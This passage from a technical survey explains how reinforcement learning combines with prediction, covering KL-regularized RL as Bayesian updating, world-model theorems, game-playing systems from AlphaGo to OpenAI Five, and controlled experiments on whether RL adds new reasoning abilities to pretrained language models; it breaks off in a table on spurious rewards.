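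Occasional random actions can overcome this. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) use them in an agent called AIQI, which predicts only the total reward that will follow each possible action, not its observations. They prove that AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best result possible from its current position. This standard is lenient, since even an agent stuck in permanent failure meets it. The proof also requires the agent's initial set of predictors to include a correct one. This is demanding because the right prediction depends on the agent's future behavior, which depends on its predictions.

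### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the usual RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model makes RL equivalent to updating probabilities on evidence. The quantity to maximize is

average reward − β · Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the base model gives to a complete answer x, and π(x) is the probability after RL. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

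π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where r(x) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule has the same form: it multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales. The base model provides the prior, and the reward acts as the evidence.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a one-line proof. The quantity to maximize equals β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. Since Z does not depend on π, the quantity rises only when this divergence falls, and it is highest when π equals π*.

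Suppose a base model gives three answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Only the last is right and earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.2. The right answer's probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) = e⁵, or about 148, which gives 1.48, while the others stay at 0.90 and 0.09. Dividing by the total of 2.47 gives probabilities of about 0.36, 0.04 and 0.60. The right answer has risen from 1 percent to 60 percent, and the first wrong answer is still ten times as likely as the second.

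| Policy | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Best policy under the formula | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Always the right answer | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

A weaker penalty allows a larger change. With β at 0.1, the probability of the right answer reaches 99.6 percent, but with β at 1 it reaches only 2.7 percent. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answers with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. For example, a model rewarded for inoffensive writing could produce the same perfectly inoffensive sentence every time.

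If the base model gives an answer a probability of zero, no finite reward can raise that probability, because zero times any number is zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that π* is the best policy among those that give only answers the base model can give. Any other policy would receive an infinite penalty.

This seems to support Pachocki's view that rewards draw out capabilities that pretraining created. But language models normally give every token a tiny probability or more, so they could produce almost any output. A program that picks legal chess moves at random could also play like a grandmaster for a whole game. With 30 moves to choose from each time, its chance of playing any particular sequence of 40 moves is about one in 10^59. If the reward is for winning and β is small enough, the formula turns this program into an excellent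 player, but it would be odd to say the skill was already there. The formula is therefore consistent with RL contributing very little or nearly everything.

In practice, training has to find a good answer before it can reinforce it. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) analyzes a method that draws N answers from the starting model and then trains only on those. If the right answer has probability p, the method misses it with probability (1 − p)^N. When p is 1 percent, 100 samples miss the answer 37 percent of the time, and it takes 299 samples to bring that risk below 5 percent. When p is one in a trillion, it takes about three trillion. This calculation treats each question separately. In a real model, training on easier questions changes the weights also used for harder ones, which may make success on the harder ones more likely. Only experiments can establish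 how far this takes a model beyond its starting point.

The formula applies to RLVR as well as RLHF, but *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that many practical algorithms only approximate the objective behind it. Some developers limit how much the model changes by stopping training early instead of using an explicit penalty. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the exact equivalence probably doesn't hold in that case, but it is still a useful guide to what training does.

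Korbak and colleagues went further and suggested that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that maximizing reward without the penalty degrades a model's writing, while a method that matches a target distribution without RL gets results comparable to RL with the penalty. They concluded that RL with the penalty works because it matches a target distribution, not because it pursues reward. Their argument is most convincing for the problem they had in mind, making models less offensive or harmful while keeping their writing fluent and varied. Variety matters less when a mathematics problem has one right answer. The target distribution also depends on the reward, and without a reward the best policy is the base model.

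### Why a capable agent must contain a world model

Sutskever argued that a good enough predictor must contain a model of the world. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that, under four main conditions, an agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain one too. The result challenges the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 view that the world is its own best model and an agent can behave intelligently without learning a model of it.

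- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
- Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out every step of a repair or else find an engineer.
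- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

A world model here means an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. The proof shows how to recover these probabilities from the agent's choices alone.

Suppose that pressing a button opens a door with an unknown probability p. A researcher asks an agent to press the button ten times and lets it choose between two goals. The first is met if the door opens at most r times, and the second if it opens more than r times. The agent chooses with its first move, going left for the first goal and right for the second. It cannot influence the door, so it should choose the more likely outcome. If p is 0.3, the door opens at most twice with probability 0.38 and at most three times with probability 0.65. As the researcher raises r from zero, a perfect agent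 therefore switches from right to left when r reaches 3. Dividing 3 by the ten presses gives an estimate of 0.3 for p. An agent with δ = 0.2 must switch at the same point, because the less likely option would fall too far short of the best.

The same procedure works for every state, action and outcome. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimated probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

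where P is the true probability. For P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.07. Reducing that to 0.007 takes goals about 100 times longer. For an accident with a probability of 0.001, the limit with 101 subgoals is about 0.005, five times the probability itself, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about rare events. An agent that pursues only immediate goals need not have a world model at all, as Richens and colleagues also prove.

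They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's last condition. The recovered models still had a low average error, which fell at about the predicted rate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the restrictions. It extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of their environment. For agents that don't act at random, goals with two alternatives are enough, and the error shrinks faster as the goals get longer. Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to limited observation applies even to an agent that cannot tell any two states apart. The goals refer to the true states,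 so the agent may reach one without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing how its world works. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

*World Models in Pieces* (2026) raises another problem. Without further assumptions, all the error in a recovered model could fall on one action in one state. The model could then have a low average error and still be badly wrong about a dangerous action.

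The theorem shows that an agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices carry enough information to reconstruct the environment. Richens and colleagues make clear that this doesn't mean the agent uses the information to plan. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information a system has from the computation it performs when it objects to including world models in the definition of reasoning.

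Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and that this strengthens the case for building explicit world models. The first conclusion follows if "model-free" means having no world model, even an implicit one. AIQI is not a counterexample, because it pursues one fixed reward rather than a wide range of goals. The second conclusion has weaker support, because the theorem applies equally to a model that an agent acquires without anyone designing it. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) adds that a world model's prediction contains no evidence beyond its inputs. An explicit model can still make that evidence easier to use, but a system that predicts reward directly could in principle choose equally well.

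### What the proofs leave open

These results show that prediction and reward can be combined, but they don't identify a training procedure that would lead to general AI. AIXI assumes unlimited computing power, and the Bayesian formula describes the end point of perfect training. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is closer to the practical problem because it calculates how many samples a learner needs to approximate that end point. The number grows with the cube of the task's length, so a task twice as long takes eight times as many samples. But the calculation assumes the learner can sample the result of any action in any state, while a real agent must first find its way to the states where it can learn something useful.

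The world-model theorem assumes an agent that is already competent. It holds however the agent was trained, so it applies equally to a system that learned about the world from text and one that learned entirely by acting. It also assumes that the agent can always return to an earlier state, which excludes irreversible mistakes.

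## Systems trained by trial and error with little human data

Games come close to the conditions these proofs assume. The rules are fixed, the result is clear, and a program can start again after any mistake. Between 2015 and 2019, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and OpenAI used games to test how much programs could learn by trial and error with fewer and fewer human examples.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

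In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves per turn and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. DeepMind's AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional on the full-size board. Its developers then removed one kind of human input after another.

| System | Human input removed | Human input that remained | Result |
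|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | | Human games, hand-designed features, rules | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Human games and hand-designed features | Rules, board symmetries, search settings tuned for Go | Beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 |
| AlphaZero | Symmetries and most tuning for each game | Rules | Won 61 percent of games against a version of AlphaGo Zero |
| MuZero | Rules, when planning ahead | Software to play the games in | Matched AlphaZero and also learned Atari games |

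AlphaGo was trained in much the same order as a modern language model, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*) first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. It was right 57 percent of the time. They then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted its weights by a policy-gradient rule, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The new network won more than 80 percent of its games against the one that had only imitated people.

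Silver and colleagues also trained a value network to predict the winner from any position. When trained on human games, the network memorized their results, so they used 30 million positions from separate games that the program had played against itself. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead by tree search, using one network to suggest moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. The imitation network worked better for suggesting moves than the stronger network trained by RL. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while RL optimizes for the single best one.

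*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games to imitate. It started with random weights and used a single network with two outputs, a probability for each move and a prediction of who would win. In every position of a training game, it ran 1,600 simulations. Each simulation followed one line of play, favoring moves that had led to good positions, had a high probability according to the network, or had rarely been tried in the search. When a simulation reached a new position, the network predicted who would win from there, and the program included that prediction in the average for each move along the way. Good moves therefore received more visits, and training adjusted the network's move probabilities to match each move's share of the visits.

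Suppose the network gives three moves, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search finds that B leads to better positions and divides its 1,600 visits into 320, 1,200 and 80. The targets are then 0.20, 0.75 and 0.05. With a step size of 1, the scores change by the target minus the old probability, which is −0.30, +0.45 and −0.15, and B's probability rises from 0.30 to about 0.46. The quantity that training pushes down is

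loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights. Here z is the result of the game, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. The search's target for move a is π(a), and the network's own probability is p(a). The second term is the next-token loss from pretraining, with the preferences of the search in place of the word that a person wrote.

This is how AlphaGo Zero got around the shortage of information in win-or-lose rewards. It received a full target in every position, even in games it lost. The targets still depended on reward, because the search relied on the network's judgments of positions, and only the results of finished games could make those judgments accurate. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes the program as its own teacher. The program learned by prediction, but from data it produced itself by playing to win.

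Self-play also kept the opponent's strength matched to the program's. Plaat (2020) explains in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on RL in games, that the program started against an opponent as weak as itself and that the two improved together, so the examples ran from easy to hard. Evenly matched players each win about half their games, and by Ord's formula a result carries the most information at that win rate.

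After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days and 4.9 million games of self-play it beat that version 100–0. A larger network trained for 40 days reached a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The Lee Sedol version was rated 3,739. Without search, the same larger network was rated 3,055, so looking ahead during play added more than 2,000 points.

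Two comparisons bear on whether human data had held AlphaGo back. In the first, Silver and colleagues trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by self-play, overtook it within 24 hours. This shows that self-play beats imitation alone, but it doesn't test imitation followed by self-play, because the imitating network had no RL. The second comparison was with AlphaGo Master, which started from human games before learning by self-play and had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11. But Master also kept AlphaGo's hand-designed features and quick simulated games, so the human games may not be why it lost.

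In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues then used almost the same settings to train their program, AlphaZero, on all three games. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi (Japanese chess) and 13 days for Go. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a world-champion program with hand-designed rules for judging positions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. It examined 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

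AlphaZero practiced far more than its short training times suggest, because 5,000 specialized chips generated the games in parallel. An earlier paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), gives a total of 44 million training games for chess. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. AlphaZero's training method was general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and nothing learned in one carried over to another.

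AlphaZero still needed the rules to work out the result of each move it considered. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which uses a learned world model instead. MuZero converts its observations into an internal state. For each action it considers, it predicts the next internal state, the immediate reward, which moves are promising and how much reward will follow. The internal state doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen, so the model can leave out details that don't affect play. LeCun's objection to models that generate every leaf on a tree therefore doesn't apply to MuZero.

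MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and did slightly better at Go. After 20 billion frames of play per game, its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041 percent, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100. On Ms. Pac-Man, a similar network trained without the model or the search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Searching further ahead helped less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. MuZero didn't use the rules to plan, but it learned by playing in software that enforced them.

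### StarCraft and Dota

StarCraft II is much harder to explore. Players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^26 possible actions at each step. Their agent, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate players in the top 22 percent from 971,000 recorded games. Imitation alone placed it above 84 percent of ranked players, and 44 days of RL then raised it above 99.8 percent.

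Plain self-play can cycle in such a game, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each new strategy beats the last one but loses to an older one. DeepMind therefore trained a league of agents. The main agents had to beat current and past members, while others, called exploiters, looked for weaknesses in them. The league produced almost 900 different players.

AlphaStar also kept using the human games during RL. A penalty like the one in RLHF discouraged it from moving far from the imitation policy, and extra rewards encouraged it to follow strategies sampled from human games. Vinyals and colleagues tested what each contributed.

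| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, RL only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from imitation | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and the extra rewards | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that takes no actions scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418, so the agent trained without human data was very weak. Starting RL from the imitation policy added only 84 points to that policy's score unless human games also guided what the agent tried.

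Vinyals and colleagues explain why with the example of an agent that fights well on the ground. To discover that aircraft are better, it would have to build and learn to use them, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Until it succeeds, each attempt makes it more likely to lose, so RL discourages further attempts. The test was small, with one map, one pairing of factions and at most 10 billion steps. It is good evidence that human data greatly reduces the experience an agent needs, but it can't show that StarCraft is impossible to learn without human data.

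OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a game of similar complexity, without imitating human players. Two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the other's base, and a game takes about 20,000 decisions per hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes ten months of self-play starting from random weights. In April 2019 the system beat the world champions, Team OG, 2–0. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 public games, including games its opponents abandoned.

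OpenAI Five learned from about two million frames every two seconds. Dota runs at 30 frames per second, so 180 days of training at that rate comes to more than 16,000 years of play. Its developers also supplied knowledge of the game. They rewarded intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, which they chose from their familiarity with Dota, and found these rewards important for successful training. They also wrote fixed scripts for buying items and restricted play to 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI Five thus shows that a system can learn a very complicated game without human examples, but it relied on its designers' understanding of Dota for some of what AlphaStar got from human replays.

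OpenAI also had trouble getting the agent to learn continuously. The game and the network changed more than 20 times during training, and OpenAI adapted the existing weights each time to avoid starting again. It later trained a new agent from scratch on the final version, using about a fifth of the computing power, and the new agent won over 98 percent of its games against the original.

### Attempts at breadth

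Each of these systems mastered a single game. In 2021, DeepMind's XLand project instead trained agents on many games. XLand is a simulated three-dimensional environment in which software generates both the landscape and the rules. The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and the training system continually chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for them. They could then make progress at games they had never seen, including forms of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

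Its 2023 successor, AdA, had to work out hidden rules, such as which objects turn into something useful when they touch. It had several attempts at each new task and a Transformer-based memory of its earlier attempts. AdA learned to experiment first and then use what it had found, and it adapted to unfamiliar tasks about as quickly as people did, without any change to its weights. Trial and error had therefore produced an ability to learn within a task, similar to the way language models use information in a conversation. But all the tasks had the same physics, the same kinds of objects and goals that the software could check, so they varied only within a narrow world.

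In 2025 Oh and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a machine could also discover the learning rule. In most RL, researchers decide what an agent should predict and how its weights should change after each experience. Oh and colleagues instead used a second network to set the targets that many agents learned from, and adjusted this network so that the agents earned more reward. The rule it discovered on the 57 Atari games beat MuZero's on those games, and beat several leading rules on games not used to discover it. Each new agent used the discovered rule but still started with no knowledge of its game. This method removes some human design from RL but still needs simulators and rewards, and discovering the rule takes even more of both.

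### Why the success did not spread to open-ended tasks

Berner and colleagues expected their methods to work in any two-team contest that is zero-sum, meaning one side gains exactly what the other loses, and that computers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of copies at once. Most jobs people do don't fit this description because they lack a fast simulator, a clear reward, or early successes to learn from.

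Systems that learn by trial and error need a simulator mostly because they need so many attempts. If a project takes a week to succeed or fail, 10,000 agents working in parallel would need about 85 years to complete 44 million attempts, the number of games AlphaZero used for chess. Better methods can reduce the number. A version of MuZero that repeatedly reanalyzed its old experience reached a median score of 731 percent on Atari with 200 million frames, a hundredth of the usual amount, or about 39 days of play per game. Learned world models, which the Dreamer agents also use, let a system practice partly on predicted experience. These engineering advances have no obvious end point. But no method can make a clinical trial or a harvest finish sooner, and some contact with the real world is necessary in principle, because an agent can't discover a model's errors from the model itself.

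Rewards raise a different difficulty, because nothing in the world determines what counts as a good essay or a fair decision in the way that the rules of Go determine who has won. People have to supply that information through examples, ratings or a written standard, and this is a limit of principle. It is an engineering problem to turn a standard into a score that an agent can't cheat, and another to deal with delayed rewards. OpenAI Five gives some reason for optimism about delayed rewards. Its developers took a skilled agent that gave weight to rewards about three minutes ahead and continued training it with horizons of 6 to 12 minutes, or thousands of decisions, which improved its play.

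Zero-sum games also reduce the need for human data. In a two-player zero-sum game, a perfect strategy can't lose on average to any opponent when the players alternate sides, so a program can in principle find it without human data. An assistant does need data about people, because two agents that practice only with each other could invent a language and use it perfectly without learning English. The assistant could get that data from interaction as well as from text.

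The main reason language models start with pretraining is the lack of early successes without it. When two programs play Go by placing stones at random, one of them still wins every game, so there is always something to learn from. A program that writes tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 attempts. If the reward gives no credit for coming close, a learner with no prior knowledge can't avoid this search, as in Hutter's example of the single rewarded action. This is a limit in principle, but only for a learner with no other information. Partial rewards, easier tasks and human examples all provide that information, and finding a good source of it for each task is an engineering problem. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose name recalls AlphaGo Zero, learned to reason by RL starting from a model pretrained on text.

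These systems can still be very hard to engineer. Plaat notes that other groups found AlphaGo Zero's results hard to reproduce because training involves many settings and the published values come without much explanation. These difficulties arose even though Go has exact rules, is easy to simulate, and allows self-play, which provides an opponent of the right strength.

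## Controlled experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, so its final scores don't show where its reasoning ability came from. To find out whether RL creates new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable, researchers compare models before and after RL, or train small models from scratch on data they fully control.

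### Reinforcement learning straight on a base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the experiment. DeepSeek's researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-weight model they had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped supervised fine-tuning because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model tried. In a short prompt, they told the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following this format, and neither depended on how the model reasoned.

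The model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per training step, or about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its responses grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its own work and tried alternative approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

DeepSeek's developers give pretraining part of the credit. The pretraining text contained much worked reasoning, and some of the web pages included answers from OpenAI's models. They think this let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones. To test whether such AI-written reasoning is necessary, they applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had released a month before the first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024,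 while Alibaba's own fine-tuned version scored 7.9 percent. RL can therefore produce strong reasoning in a model that was never trained on a reasoning model's output, though this one had been trained on plenty of ordinary mathematics.

The results depended heavily on the starting model. In early trials with models of 7 and 16 billion weights, responses became longer and more repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Only models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially. Qwen2-Math-7B is an exception, probably because its makers had specialized it in mathematics.

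### Measuring what a model can do in many tries

An average score hides the difference between a problem that a model solves once in 50 tries and one that it never solves. Researchers therefore measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 2 percent, pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Researchers don't know p, so they draw more than k answers, count the correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k would include at least one correct answer. For example, if 2 answers out of 10 are correct, a random selection of 5 includes a correct one 78 percent of the time.

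RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100 at the same time. Suppose a test has only two problems, A and B.

| | Success per try on A | Success per try on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 93% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across a wide range of open models.

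| Field | Starting models | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Six benchmarks, including MATH-500, Minerva and AIME 2024 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics tests used values of k up to 128 on most benchmarks and up to 1,024 on the smallest and hardest. The RL-trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

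The lists of solved problems fit the same account. One base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

Yue and colleagues also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through an RL run on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others.

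| Training steps | Pass@1 on training problems | Pass@1 on new problems | Pass@256 on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

They conclude that RLVR, as developers practiced it, reweights solutions that the base model can already produce. They think this is because the model mostly samples responses that pretraining made likely, and unlikely responses are usually nonsense and get no reward.

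Much of the loss of breadth may come from repeating a small set of training problems, which a developer could avoid with more data. In the table, the model improved almost equally on training problems and new ones during the first 150 steps, and its pass@256 fell by less than a point. After that, it improved mainly on the training problems, and pass@256 fell by another 4.4 points.

### Whether the reasoning behind the answers is sound

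At large k, a model can also succeed by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1,024 of about 64 percent.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes get right without reasoning, which left 18, and found similar curves. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. Five of the six AIME problems with a clear verdict had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, as did 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, an easier set. In programming, where guesses almost never pass all the tests, the base models also overtook the trained ones.

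Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that luck still distorts the comparison, so they counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of it, at up to 1,024 tries. This produced far too much text for people to read, so a smaller AI model judged each solution several times.

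The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is stronger evidence because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on easier tests, where the base model needed only a few tries. Wen and colleagues suggest that there was no difference on Minerva because DAPO-Qwen-32B's RL training used only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

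They also explain how a reward that depends only on the answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and flawed reasoning 20 percent of the time, and the model reasons correctly in one attempt in ten. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27. Attempts with correct reasoning earn 0.63 more than this on average and attempts with flawed reasoning earn 0.07 less, so training favors correct reasoning. The argument fails on questions where a flawed shortcut gives the right answer as often as correct reasoning does.

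The AI judge is the weakest part of this evidence. It was trained on the output of an RL-trained reasoning model, so it may be more likely to accept solutions written in that style. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand, and the RL-trained model kept its lead even when a solution counted only if every repeated verdict was favorable. But the result concerns one pair of models and is clear only in competition mathematics.

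### Longer training and broader search

Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would let a model solve problems that its starting model could not. Nvidia researchers tested this in 2025 with a method called ProRL, training a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They kept the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model but periodically replaced the reference with a recent version of the model, so it could keep changing. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed however many tries it had, while the trained model almost always succeeded. But on some mathematics tests, pass@k at large k fell, as it had for Yue and colleagues. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the starting model had been weakest.

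Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, built a stricter test from high-school competition problems. They started with 53,682 problems and kept those that a 7-billion-weight reasoning model failed in all 16 tries but a stronger OpenAI model could answer. For each of a range of open models, they then identified the problems in a random sample of these that the model failed in all 1,024 tries. RL-trained models of 1.5 billion weights, including ProRL's, solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems that their starting models had failed. Skywork-OR1, a 7-billion-weight model, solved 21 percent.

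Mayilvahanan and colleagues count every such success as an expansion of the model's abilities, which is too generous. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each try has about a 36 percent chance of failing all 1,024 tries, so the starting model would solve some of these problems if it tried again. But the initial screening also removed problems that a larger model could solve fairly easily, and those may be the ones a small model could most easily learn to solve through RL. The test is good evidence that RL had added little to these models' ability to solve very hard math problems, but it can't rule out progress on moderately hard ones.

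One reason may be that the models had too few attempts at each problem during training. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores started rising again, whereas further training with 16 attempts eventually lowered them. If a correct approach has a probability of 0.5 percent, 16 attempts miss it 92 percent of the time and 512 attempts miss it only 8 percent of the time. When the model misses a correct approach, rewarding the approaches it did sample can make the correct one even less likely.

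Even 512 attempts do not help on problems that the model never solves. To help the model solve them, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum that sets the choice and order of training problems.

### Building new skills from old ones

A model might also acquire a new ability by combining skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by teaching a language model invented operations on strings of letters. They then used RL to train it on problems that applied two operations in a row, without showing it the definitions again. The model learned to solve these problems and could also handle longer sequences of operations than it had practiced. Neither RL on single operations nor fine-tuning on correct solutions to the two-step problems had this effect.

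*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new lines of reasoning by improving smaller steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 tries. If RL raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it solves the problem 35 percent of the time. Both sides can therefore be right, because RL has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but the model now solves whole problems that it almost never solved before.

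*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) provides direct evidence of such a change in a controlled setting. On its hardest problems, the basic step-by-step method fits poorly within the permitted answer length. The pretrained model almost never solved these problems, even in 1,024 tries, but after RL it reliably solved them within 16. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers improved it faster at first, especially on easier problems, but then stopped helping while RL continued to help. RL probably did better because it also learned from failures, as in the earlier comparison with fine-tuning on successes.

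*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) goes further by controlling all three stages. It uses synthetic problems built from known elementary operations, so the researchers could control exactly what each model saw at every stage and check each step of its reasoning. RL raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the RL problems were at the edge of the model's ability, difficult but still within reach. RL could also transfer a skill to a different kind of setting, but only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. With the same total compute, midtraining followed by RL did better than RL alone.

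These conditions explain much of the disagreement. Most of the mathematics tests that Yue and colleagues used contained problems the base models could already solve within a few hundred tries, so RL could add few newly solvable problems. ProRL's logic puzzles left more room for such gains. The synthetic experiments show that RL can extend what a model can do in practice, but not how often this happens when the pretraining data cover most of the internet.

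### Gains from random and wrong rewards

A model's score can rise after RL even if it learned nothing from the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward, including some with no useful information, and tested it on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
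| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
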